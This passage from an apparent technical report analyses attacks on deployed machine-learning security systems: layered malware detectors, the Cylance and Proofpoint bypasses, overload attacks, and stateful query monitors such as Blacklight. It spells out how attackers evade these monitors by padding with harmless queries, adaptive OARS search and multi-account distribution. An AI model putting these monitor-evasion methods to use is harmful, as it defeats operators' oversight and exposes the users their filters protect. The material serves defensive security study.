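If the second layer can release files early, those files never reach the third layer. If an attacker can make it do so 60% of the time, the system misses 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, even if the second layer blocks all the others. That is sixty times as many as before, and most of the increase comes from the early exit. If the second layer were just as easy to fool but could not release anything, the third layer would still catch nine out of ten of the files that fooled it, and the system would miss 0.6%.

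More generally, let a be the share of malicious files that pass the first layer, r the share of those that the second layer releases, and c the share that the third layer would miss. The early exit raises the overall miss rate by

a × r × (1 − c).

So how much security an early exit loses depends on how much malware the skipped layer would have caught. Skipping a third layer that catches nothing does not reduce security. A wrong label from Gmail's router likewise made a file skip a layer.

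Multiplying the miss rates also gives the wrong result if the layers miss the same files. If all three layers in the example missed the same 10% of files, the system would miss 10%, no better than one layer alone.

SLIFER is one of the few systems where this can be checked with real numbers, because only an alarm ends its scan early. Ponte and colleagues took 1,000 malicious files that SLIFER's best static model detected, and tried to make the model accept them by inserting content from legitimate programs. This worked for 388 files, a component success rate of 39%. The full pipeline still caught 86% of those, so about 54 files got through, an end-to-end success rate of roughly 5%. A second attack, which added bytes at the end of the file, got past the model 469 times and the full pipeline about 61 times.

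Without the behaviour layer, detection of the 388 altered files fell from 86% to 76%. The other layers missed 24% of the files, and the behaviour layer caught about four in ten of these. On its own, it caught 45% of all the altered files. The two rates are close, so its mistakes seem to have been largely independent of the other layers'. The combined miss rate was roughly the product of the other layers' miss rate and the behaviour layer's, which was high at 55%. Half of the files that escaped did so because the emulator crashed on them and the pipeline released them by default.

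This result is good evidence that ordinary layered security is often enough. An attack that worked on the model alone 39% of the time worked on the whole system 5% of the time, even though nobody had made the model more robust. But the attacker was not adaptive. The researchers designed the attack to fool one static model and did not try to avoid the signatures.

### Why signatures caught so many altered files

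In the SLIFER tests, signatures mattered more than the behaviour layer, even though they only recognise known patterns. Without signatures, detection of the altered files fell to 71%.

One reason is that these attacks only add material, so any byte pattern in the original program that matches a signature is still there after the attack. The added material can also match a signature. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, found an example when larger insertions unexpectedly made their attack less successful. One of the legitimate programs they took content from contained a suspicious-looking text pattern. The signature for that pattern had an exception that spared the legitimate program, but the exception no longer applied when a fragment of that program was inserted into another file.

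The figures for OBELISK suggest that such accidents explain most of the signatures' success against uninformed attackers. On ordinary test data, the first layer correctly classified about 13% of all files. Just under half of the files were malware, so this is somewhat more than a quarter of the malicious ones. The signatures stopped a similar share of attacks, about 25%, when the attacker knew them and avoided triggering them. They stopped 75% when the attacker did not know them, and the difference came from traces left by careless attacks.

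Keeping the signatures secret therefore made a large difference, but Ponte and colleagues think an attacker could realistically obtain them, because products often store them on the customer's computer. Some products also store the static model there, and partial knowledge of this kind was enough to evade Cylance, a commercial detector. OBELISK's signatures came from public collections, so an attacker who guessed this could have avoided many of them without stealing them.

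Added material can also defeat some signatures. Some apply only to files below a certain size, to avoid false alarms on large legitimate programs. In the SLIFER tests, the extra bytes pushed a few malicious files over the limit, and signatures that had matched the originals no longer fired. Signatures can also block legitimate software. The 2025 study used about 2,700 public signatures without checking them first, and these blocked almost 1% of legitimate programs. Adjusting a threshold could not reduce that figure, because a signature either matches or doesn't. For OBELISK, the team discarded every signature that had raised a false alarm on the training data. The remaining 236 raised almost none on the test data.

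The 2025 study and the OBELISK results appear to conflict on whether training on less data reduces robustness, but only OBELISK has signatures in every version. In the 2025 study, a system with a model trained only on files that the signatures had missed was more robust than a model trained on everything with no signatures in front of it. That advantage probably came from the signatures and not from the smaller training set, since OBELISK became less robust when its models trained on less data.

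### Attacks that slow the system down

An attack on OBELISK can slow the system down even if the system detects it. The added content makes files larger, so the second layer takes longer to extract their features. More importantly, an altered file that the first two layers can't classify goes to the third layer, an emulator, which is the slowest part of the system. Ponte and colleagues found that attacks increased the average processing time, and they plan to study whether an attacker could overload the third layer on purpose.

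This might take little extra traffic. Suppose, for example, that a company scans 10,000 files an hour and sends 5% of them to the emulator. At eight seconds each, these 500 files need about 67 minutes of computing time. If an attacker adds 1,000 files that all reach the emulator, traffic grows by only 10%, but the emulator's computing time triples to about 200 minutes.

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate overload on systems that analyse images. In one system, a detector looks for people and vehicles in traffic pictures and passes each vehicle to a model that reads licence plates and needs much more computation. The researchers made small changes to the pictures so that the detector reported large numbers of vehicles that weren't there. For ten pictures, calls to the plate reader rose from 6 to 9,315. The system's speed fell from 0.578 pictures per second to 0.006.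 They had full access to the models and attacked a realistic test installation, not a system in public use.

In a separate run of 100 pictures, a single altered one was enough to halve the speed. Li and colleagues also tried non-AI mitigations. Processing requests in batches helped only slightly. Limiting the length of the queues between models restored half to two thirds of the normal speed, but it did so by discarding about 96% of the detections. The queues do not separate real vehicles from false ones, so the system would discard real vehicles too while the speed display looked almost normal.

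Unlike a traffic camera, a malware scanner can hold a file until the emulator is free. But this delays legitimate files too, and if the operator releases files that have waited too long, attackers can also bypass the third layer by overloading the emulator. Li and colleagues propose separate limits for each route through a system, and alarms for when use of a resource-intensive route suddenly rises, but they have not tested either.

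Delay can also help an attacker because some antivirus products run the first layers on the customer's computer and the behaviour analysis in the cloud. Malware that gets past the local layers may have time to do damage before the cloud analysis finishes.

### The layer nobody attacked

Ponte and colleagues attacked the first two layers of OBELISK but not the third, because published attacks on behaviour models lacked usable code, worked only on abstract features instead of real programs, or needed old, unmaintained software. They did not run a query attack against the complete system because each query might have had to wait for the emulator. They also did not separately test packing and obfuscation, which malware authors commonly use to disguise a program's code.

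The third layer went untested, but that is little reason to think it is robust. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues) presents an attack that changes real programs to evade behaviour models, but the attack depends on one of the outdated platforms. *How to train your antivirus* (Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes models that work from behaviour reports as vulnerable to evasion, and sets out to harden one that a well-known antivirus company uses.

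An attacker may not need to fool the model if the malware can detect that it is running in a test environment and behave harmlessly there. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) reports on 228 publicly available checks for such environments, of which 17 succeeded against at least one of four major sandboxes. Malware needs only one check that works on the sandbox it runs in. Even without an attacker, laboratory results may overstate this layer's accuracy. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that models trained on sandbox records became much less accurate on real users' computers.

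Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness figures are probably too optimistic. They argue that a stronger attacker would only reinforce their comparison between the versions, since an attack on the complete system would do at least as well as theirs. This doesn't quite follow, because part of the standard version's lead comes from sending more files to the third layer. By the formula above, the benefit of doing so approaches zero as that layer's miss rate approaches 100%, so an attacker who could also evade the third layer would hurt the standard version most. That version might still lead because its models trained on more data, but its lead would be smaller, and its users would still wait four seconds for every file.

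## How secrecy failed for two security products, Cylance and Proofpoint

Attackers who knew OBELISK's signatures or its static model evaded it more often than those who knew nothing about it, so vendors have reason to keep such parts secret. In 2019, researchers showed that two commercial vendors had failed to do so. Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, reverse-engineered the Cylance antivirus program on the firm's own computers. Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security used the scores that Proofpoint's spam filter wrote into each message to work out how it classified mail.

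### How text from a game got malware past Cylance

Cylance, a BlackBerry company, sold antivirus software that relied mainly on a neural network. Skylight wanted to test this kind of "pure AI" product. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said they chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download. Skylight also tried to get a rival product from CrowdStrike, but that was harder. The project took about a week, including the blog post about it.

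Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance scored a Windows program. The product turned the file into 7,000 features, based on properties such as its timestamp, its structure and the text inside it. A neural network converted these to 256 values, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. The product logged this score on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the safest.

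Cylance had tried to hide how its model worked by obscuring the code and encrypting the model. But the product had to decrypt the model to use it, so the key was in the product too. The researchers could also make the product's code score any file they chose, so they could test ideas before they understood the model in detail.

A separate mechanism could overrule the network. It held a few dozen groups of known programs, and a file that closely resembled one of these groups counted as safe or malicious regardless of the network's score. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added the mechanism in a hurry to correct the network's false alarms and catch malware it missed. The researchers considered making malware resemble a program in one of the safe groups, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change.

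The researchers also used the safe list to choose a program to copy text from, since each group on the list had a name and one was the name of a popular online game. They suspected that Cylance had retrained the network after adding the exception for the game, and that the network had learned to treat the game's text as a sign of safe software. When they added text from the game to a known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. The file was cleared because of the network's own bias rather than the safe list, though nobody outside Cylance has confirmed how the bias arose.

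*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calls this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, which Lowd and Meek described for spam filters in 2005. A simple spam filter is a linear model in which words common in ordinary mail have negative weights. If a message scores 4 points above the threshold and each good word subtracts 0.25, 16 good words bring it down to the threshold. The spammer does not have to remove anything. Cylance's network was more complicated, but there too, added text could outweigh everything else in the file.

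Skylight tried the method on 384 malicious files, and with its strongest version 340 of them (88.54%) passed as safe. This is a component success rate because it counts only scores. Skylight also ran several altered hacking tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product stopped the tools. For those few files, the attack defeated the whole product, though a company would normally have other defences too, such as a mail filter.

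Cylance measured a lower success rate of 50% in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate. An attacker who has the product can test each altered file in private and send only those that pass. At a 50% success rate, the attacker discards half the files, but nearly all the files sent will get past the model if the victim runs the same version.

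### Cylance's reply and its fix

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance, because it did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. In its first reply, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that an attacker could bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) called the component "one of the anti-malware components", said the bypass worked only in certain circumstances and denied that it was universal. The company pointed to its other protections for memory, scripts and attached devices, but did not claim that any of them would have stopped the altered files.

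Cylance's fix added checks for manipulated features before they reached the model, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. All three are AI-specific mitigations. Cylance applied them to its cloud scoring first and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

CERT expected the patch to block the text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find, but it thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade detection. It based this mainly on experience with image models, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes evasion harder. It advised customers to add other layers, such as scanning in the mail server or web proxy, and told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

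In September, the testing company SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others. The updated product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). This is useful evidence that the fix worked against known methods, but Cylance had requested the test. The summary of the test does not give the number of files or mention whether SE Labs searched the updated model for new biases, as an adaptive attacker would.

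SE Labs tested CylancePROTECT, the business edition. On 7 September, more than six weeks after the fix was announced, Skylight reported that the original attack still worked on the home edition. Skylight had not been able to check the business edition, so the two results are compatible. They show that a quick fix for one product may leave users of a related product exposed.

### The scores in Proofpoint's message headers

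Pearce and Landers gave their talk, *42* (2019), at DerbyCon, a security conference in the United States, on the day of Skylight's update. Proofpoint's filter attached a header to each message with details of its spam score. Recipients rarely look at such headers, but Proofpoint's customers used them to see the results in other software. Outsiders could also get the headers by writing to a customer's address that did not exist, because the customer's mail server could return the message with the header still attached.

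Each returned message gave the sender a text and its score, the kind of data needed to train a substitute model. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe collecting this data and building a "copy-cat model". They could then carry out a transfer attack by studying the copy on their own computers to learn which words improved a score, and using those words in emails to the real filter. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the resulting emails went undetected, but gives no success rate.

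MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that runs the public register of vulnerabilities, lists the Proofpoint flaw as *CVE-2019-20634*. Proofpoint swapped two digits in the title of its advisory, writing 20364, and Raff and colleagues copied the mistake into their references. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) calls the flaw the first exploited vulnerability in a machine learning system to enter the US National Vulnerability Database. CERT listed no CVE number for the Cylance flaw.

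The entry gives the flaw a low severity rating, 3.7 out of 10. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality, because the scores leaked, but no loss of integrity, even though the NIST taxonomy classifies evasion as an integrity violation. The rating therefore reflects how serious the leak itself was, and little of the harm from spam that gets through as a result.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the leak affected only a small part of its protection. MLX, the engine that Pearce and Landers studied, detects spam and is not used to detect malware. The score they copied was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block mail. Most customers also had a newer spam engine. Proofpoint says nobody could copy this engine from a batch of old scores, because it updates in real time and separately for each recipient. The leak did not affect Proofpoint's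 separate product against targeted attacks.

These arguments are reasonable, but they come from the vendor, and Proofpoint did not publish a test of the newer engine against the emails. It said that the "vast majority" of customers used that engine, so some did not. Other components look for viruses, but they give those customers little protection against phishing emails that do harm without containing malware.

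### What is left after closing the leak

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses at the filter, before their own servers could return it. Customers could also remove the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective. Both are non-AI mitigations that take little effort. They hide the scores from outsiders but do not make the model harder to fool.

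Suppose a spam filter's score is the sum of 1,000 word weights. If the attacker can see the scores, each message gives one equation, and 1,000 well-chosen messages are enough to calculate every weight. With the scores hidden, each answer of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one bit of information. Learning each weight to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits, so the attacker needs at least about 10,000 messages. Hiding the scores means the attacker needs at least about ten times as many messages, but can still copy the filter.

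Anyone can send mail, and an attacker with a mailbox behind the filter can see which messages arrive. Limiting the number of attempts might help, but an attacker can also train a substitute on other collections of spam and ordinary mail without querying Proofpoint's filter. In the early PDF experiments, true labels were enough to train a substitute. Substitutes built before the leak was closed also remain useful until the filter changes enough.

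Cylance had no comparable leak to close. It could have slowed the researchers by removing the scores from its log and the name of the game from its list. But the product must contain a working model to scan files offline, and anyone who has the product can study that model. A secret key like the one that protects Gmail's file-type classifier would not solve this, because Cylance would have had to ship the key too.

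A vendor could keep the model on its own servers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector as if it were hosted this way. The attacker submitted the features of various files, received only "malicious" or "benign" in return, and trained a substitute model on the answers. Adversarial examples built on the substitute fooled the real model. Cloud scoring makes the attack harder than a white-box one and lets the vendor monitor queries, but the model itself can remain just as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

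Vendors can also restrict sales. CrowdStrike avoided Skylight's test partly because its product was hard to obtain. But restricting sales might not keep out a criminal who sets up a front company or breaks into a customer's computer, and it doesn't suit a product for home users.

Licence terms are an even weaker defence. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined whether attacks on machine learning break the main US anti-hacking law, under typical terms of service that forbid reverse engineering. They considered liability for evasion unlikely because they assumed the attacker only sends inputs and reads the outputs. They gave Cylance as an example, but Skylight reverse engineered that product extensively, so the assumption does not hold there. They thought copying a model through its outputs could be illegal under a broad reading of the law, but not under a narrow one. Under either reading, licence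 terms are more likely to deter researchers who publish under their own names than criminals who are already breaking the law.

### Whether the products needed more robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations can manage without robust models, but they make an exception for Cylance. Vendors sell antivirus software to home users, so attackers can study it as closely as they like. For this reason, they consider robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" in this case. The vendor's response supports their view, because all three parts of the fix made the model harder to fool.

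One known defence would have addressed this attack directly. A monotonic classifier follows the rule that if file x' has every feature of file x and possibly more, then

f(x') ≥ f(x),

where f is the estimated probability of malware. Adding text from a game can then never make a file look safer. Raff and colleagues cite work on such models among the possible mitigations. The drawback is that the model also cannot use genuine signs of safety, so it is likely to raise more false alarms, the problem that Cylance's safe list was probably there to solve.

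But the SLIFER tests suggest that additional layers could have stopped many of these attacks, since they caught most of the malware that fooled the static model through similar additions. Skylight itself recommended combining machine learning with traditional detection. Attackers can also study signatures on their own computers, but to evade them they have to change the malware itself, not just add to it as they could with Cylance.

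Raff and colleagues think Proofpoint needed no particular mitigation, because Pearce and Landers did not attack the other parts of the system. But those parts were therefore untested, and they might not have stopped the emails. Raff and colleagues rely on Proofpoint's own advisory for the claim that the risk was low. They are probably still right, since one more spam message usually does little damage and the leak was easy to close. The conclusion is less certain for customers who had only the older engine.

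Eykholt and colleagues see attacks on deployed models mainly as failures of ordinary security. They studied four cases, including Proofpoint but not Cylance, and found that the attackers could either query the model freely or obtain a copy of it. In their view, researchers concentrate on the final step, fooling the model, and neglect the preparation that a defender could detect or prevent. The Proofpoint case fits this view well, because without the header, Pearce and Landers would have lost the scores they used to train their substitute model.

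They go too far in suggesting that nobody had discussed measures outside the model in such cases, since Proofpoint had recommended two. Their explanation also fits Cylance less well. Skylight prepared its attack on its own machines, where Cylance could not monitor or limit the queries, and the model was there because the product needed it. Better ordinary security could have made Skylight's work take longer than a week, and additional layers could have caught more of the altered files, but neither would have corrected the network's learned bias towards the game.

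### What MITRE ATLAS records

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes the Cylance and Proofpoint cases. It classes both as exercises, according to copies of its entries in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *ProofPoint Evasion*. This means that researchers demonstrated the attacks, and the entries are not evidence that criminals used them. The vendor's own staff ran the Kaspersky test, which is also in ATLAS.

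For their 2025 paper, Raff and colleagues selected eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, and filled out the list with well-known research. Only Cylance and Proofpoint involved malware or spam detectors. The 2025 Gmail test was more recent, but it too was run by researchers with the operator's permission.

Raff and colleagues attribute the lack of observed attacks partly to the effort such attacks require. Malware authors can disguise a program with readily available packing tools instead of studying a detector's model. This is plausible, but even if attacks were common, public records would probably miss many of them. Criminals have no reason to report a method that works, and a vendor that discovers a missed file may not be able to tell whether someone designed it to fool the model.

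## What limiting and monitoring queries can stop

A vendor that keeps its model on a server, instead of shipping it to customers as Cylance did, can log, limit, charge for or refuse every query. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers studying evasion have largely ignored this advantage. In their experiment, simple monitoring stopped most query attacks. But attacks that other researchers designed to get past such monitoring succeeded almost every time.

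### Why probing is visible

Security engineers use the term "reconnaissance" for the probing that comes before an attack. In a query attack, this probing is usually easy to notice because the operator sees a rapid series of nearly identical inputs. Login pages often lock an account after several wrong passwords, and Eykholt and colleagues ask why a model should go on answering a user who keeps trying to fool it.

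Eykholt and colleagues trace the problem to the way researchers test defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues found that most proposed defences were easy to overcome, and warned against limiting a simulated attacker to a few thousand attempts. That advice is sound for testing whether a model is robust, but Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers now expect every defence to work on an isolated model against an attacker with unlimited access. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

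One of the 2023 attacks that Eykholt and colleagues criticise targets software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has full access to the model. In a weaker version, the attacker knows only part of the hospital's access log, but they estimate that this part still covers 24,749 accesses in a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. Ordinary access limits would probably stop this attack before the model's robustness mattered.

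### A detector that remembers 50 queries

Eykholt and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, to measure how visible probing is. They used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and trained one version of the model normally and another with adversarial training. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method that takes repeated small steps along the model's gradient, and Square, a black-box method that tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

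Without monitoring, both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials against both versions. Adversarial training only raised the average number of queries needed, from about 7 to 21 for PGD and from 63 to 72 for Square. The researchers then tested three detectors, each of which compared every new query with the last 50 and ended the trial if two were too similar. The best known, Blacklight, rounds off the pixel values, turns segments of the image into short codes called hashes, and checks how many hashes two images share.

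| Detector | PGD wins, ordinary model | PGD wins, adversarially trained model | Square wins, ordinary model | Square wins, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest pixel difference | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Every detector worked better when the model was also harder to fool. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each round of queries fools the model with probability s, and that after a failed round the detector catches the attacker with probability d. The attacker eventually wins with probability

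s / (s + (1 − s) × d).

Without a detector, d is 0, and the attacker eventually succeeds even if s is very small. If d is 0.9, the attacker succeeds about 43% of the time when s is 0.4, but only 6% when s is 0.05. These values are invented, but PGD's results against Blacklight follow the same pattern, falling from 41 successes to 7 with adversarial training. The training forced the attacker to make more attempts, and the detector made each extra attempt risky. It also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 83%.

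The PGD results are a poor guide to real white-box attackers, who can normally run PGD on their own copy of the model and send only the finished picture. The Square results are more relevant to a model on a server. Adversarial training also helped the detector against Square, but less than it did against PGD.

The 100 wins without a detector are also hard to reconcile with another of the team's tests, which limited the change to each picture. In that test, the adversarially trained model classified 52% of pictures correctly under PGD and 81% under Square. The most likely explanation is that, in some of the wins, repeated trials let changes add up beyond that limit. If so, the detectors prevented fewer realistic attacks than the drop from 100 suggests.

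### Hiding the attack among harmless queries

In tests with Blacklight and the adversarially trained model, Eykholt and colleagues next let the attacker send unrelated pictures between rounds to push earlier attack queries out of the detector's memory. With 7, 15 and 35 harmless rounds, PGD's wins rose from 7 out of 100 to 14, 20 and 25, respectively, and Square's rose from 13 to 16, 19 and 23. They also counted a false alarm on a harmless picture as a win for the attacker, so some of the additional wins may not be successful evasions. The last Square result accounts for only 90 of the 100 trials.

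The paper puts the attacker's success rate at almost 100% with more than 35 harmless rounds, but its table stops at 35. The claim is plausible, since a detector can't match a new query to one it no longer stores. Eykholt and colleagues object that the attacker has to guess the size of the memory and send many more queries. However, an attack with seven rounds has only six gaps, so filling each with 50 harmless pictures adds 300 queries.

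A longer memory is a better defense. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) explains that Blacklight's developers intended it to use one store for all users, which the operator would empty about once a day. The developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack. The 50-query memory in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment therefore made hiding much easier than it would be against Blacklight as designed.

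### False alarms among many users

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea of detecting an attack from a history of queries, which researchers call a stateful defence. The original version kept a separate history for each account and banned the account if its queries were too similar. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that this assumes the operator can link queries to particular people, and that those people don't cooperate much. Feng and colleagues beat the original version by spreading their attacks over 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the method, and succeeded in at least 98% of cases.

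A shared history for all users closes this gap, but it also means comparing queries from unrelated users, which could cause false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found that Blacklight raised none on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. This is encouraging, particularly for the landmarks, which many people photograph from the same spot. But these are research datasets, and a real service may receive the same file repeatedly or a stream of images from a fixed camera.

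Other tests found more false alarms. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.2% on about a million small images. At that rate, a service with 10 million queries a day would wrongly reject 20,000. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed stills from video cameras into the traffic, and Blacklight's average false-alarm rate rose to 31% in one set of tests and 42% in another. Most of these alarms came from the stills. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid false alarms, the share of attack queries it detected fell from 97% to 67% in the first set and from 91% to 54% in the second.

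*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) treats this trade-off as fundamental and derives upper limits on detection rates. Its severity depends on the service. An operator who expects distinct holiday photographs can use a stricter detector than one who analyses security footage.

Lee and colleagues try to improve the trade-off with a second check. Their detector first collects sequences of similar queries, then examines whether the model's confidence changes systematically over the sequence. In an attack it usually does, because each query depends on earlier answers. Stills from a camera may also look alike, but they don't depend on the model's answers. This check reduced the average false-alarm rate to 6% or less, and the detector still caught practically all the attack queries.

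### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Any detector that rejects similar queries gives the attacker information, since each rejection shows that the latest query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information to adapt six known attacks. Their method, OARS, estimates how different the queries must be to avoid rejection, then keeps them about that far apart while the search continues.

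Against Blacklight, none of the six original attacks succeeded on any of three image datasets. Once adapted, at least one attack per dataset succeeded on 99% or more of the 100 test images. The weakest result was 38% on one dataset, but an attacker can choose the best method, so a defender has to stop all of them. The researchers also broke three other stateful defences, including one for industrial malware.

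Blacklight did slow the attackers down. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without it and 1,500 with it. At the typical cloud price of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this added less than a dollar to the cost. In the most expensive case Feng and colleagues report, the added cost was about $18.

Changing the similarity threshold so that Blacklight rejected more queries helped little. False alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The operator could also hide rejections by returning random labels, but legitimate users would then sometimes get wrong answers without knowing it, and Feng and colleagues think an attacker could recognise the random labels from their distribution.

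*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attackers to comparing individual queries. Lee and colleagues' method looks at whole sequences of queries, which may avoid both problems. They tested the first stage of their detector against two attacks adapted with OARS, using 20 images from each of two datasets. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries.

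This result is promising, but the attacks may have been weaker than Feng and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, while Feng and colleagues' versions of the same two methods beat it on 82% and 98% of images. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to disguise the changes in confidence that the second stage is designed to detect.

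Another problem is that the new detector classifies a sequence only after at least 15 similar queries, and some attacks need far fewer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a version of Square that slightly rotated and shifted each picture fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 33% of images despite Blacklight, after an average of about two queries. Two queries give any detector little evidence, so a model this easy to fool needs some other protection.

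### The cost of flagged queries

The operator of a filter for malware or banned images can also watch for users who keep submitting files that the filter classifies as bad. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call these flagged queries and write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one, such as a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the upload limits and penalties of two social networks that a flagged query costs the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Existing attacks did not account for this difference, and the filter flagged at least half of their queries.

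An attacker can often reduce this share by searching differently. Many attacks repeatedly look for the point between a harmless image and a banned one where the filter's output changes. If there are 1,000 possible positions, halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. Moving one position at a time from the harmless end takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg.

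Debenedetti and colleagues tried a search of this kind on a commercial detector of sexual images. It needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172 to reach a given size of change, but the total number of queries rose from 225 to 311. Meta blocked users from posting for a day after seven violations, and they calculate that an attacker on a platform with that rule would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. They did not demonstrate this on a real platform, and the commercial detector did not penalise flagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports further improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

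Eykholt and colleagues reply that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is reasonable if someone investigates the alerts and can link the attacker's accounts. An operator could also combine the two kinds of monitoring. An attacker who approaches the decision boundary from the harmless side in tiny steps avoids flags but sends many nearly identical images, which a similarity detector might notice. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test similarity detectors.

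### Which attackers each control stops

A login requirement stops attackers who can't get an account. If a model serves only an organisation's own staff, that may be nearly all outsiders. Eykholt and colleagues note that software that looks for malware or unusual traffic on a company network doesn't have to show its results to outsiders. An attacker then has to guess what the model decided from side effects, such as malware that suddenly stops reporting back. On a public service, a login mainly lets the operator count queries and ban accounts. It delays attackers who have to open new accounts, but does not stop insiders or paying customers.

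Charging for queries at ordinary prices does little to prevent attacks. The most successful attack on Blacklight with ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, took an average of 10,551 queries, which would cost roughly $11 to $16. This might deter someone who is just curious, but not a criminal who expects to earn more. A price high enough to deter criminals would probably drive away legitimate customers first. Requiring payment may be more useful for making extra accounts harder to open, for example if each needs a different bank card.

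A rate limit delays a query attack by an amount that is easy to calculate. If an attack needs Q queries, each account may send L a day and the attacker has K accounts, it takes about

Q / (L × K) days.

If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,540 queries takes one account 16 days, but 16 accounts can finish it in a day. An attack that needs 200 queries takes one account two days. The delay is most useful if the operator uses it to investigate or to change the model so that the attacker has to start again. A rate limit can stop an attack outright if the attacker has a deadline or can't easily get more accounts.

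Similarity detection stops standard query attacks, even when the queries come from many accounts, provided the operator keeps a history shared across accounts. It only delays attackers who adapt to it, at least in the versions Feng and colleagues tested. It also misses attackers who succeed within the first few queries.

None of these controls reliably stops an attacker who has an account and has already built a working adversarial example elsewhere. A white-box or transfer attack may look like a single ordinary upload to the service. Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks out of their study and suggest combining stateful defences with defences designed for transfer attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks developed on the target itself, but the Magika tests showed that using several substitute models can make up much of the difference.

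Monitoring can still hinder an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's scores. But training data should be varied, so these queries need not resemble each other. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers an attacker who copies a chatbot through many accounts, each no busier than a typical user's. No single account is unusual, so any sign of the attack is in the pattern across accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore compares whole batches of traffic, from one account or many, with normal traffic.

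## Face verification and the Chinese tax invoice fraud

Starting in 2018, criminals in Shanghai used animated photographs of other people to pass the facial identity check on a government platform. The fraud produced false tax invoices with a total face value of about 500 million yuan ($77 million). The criminals did this to make money, whereas researchers attacked Gmail, Cylance and Proofpoint to test those systems. Each attempt in Shanghai probably looked to the server like one person holding up a phone, so query monitoring would have had little to detect.

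### What the criminals did and what they earned

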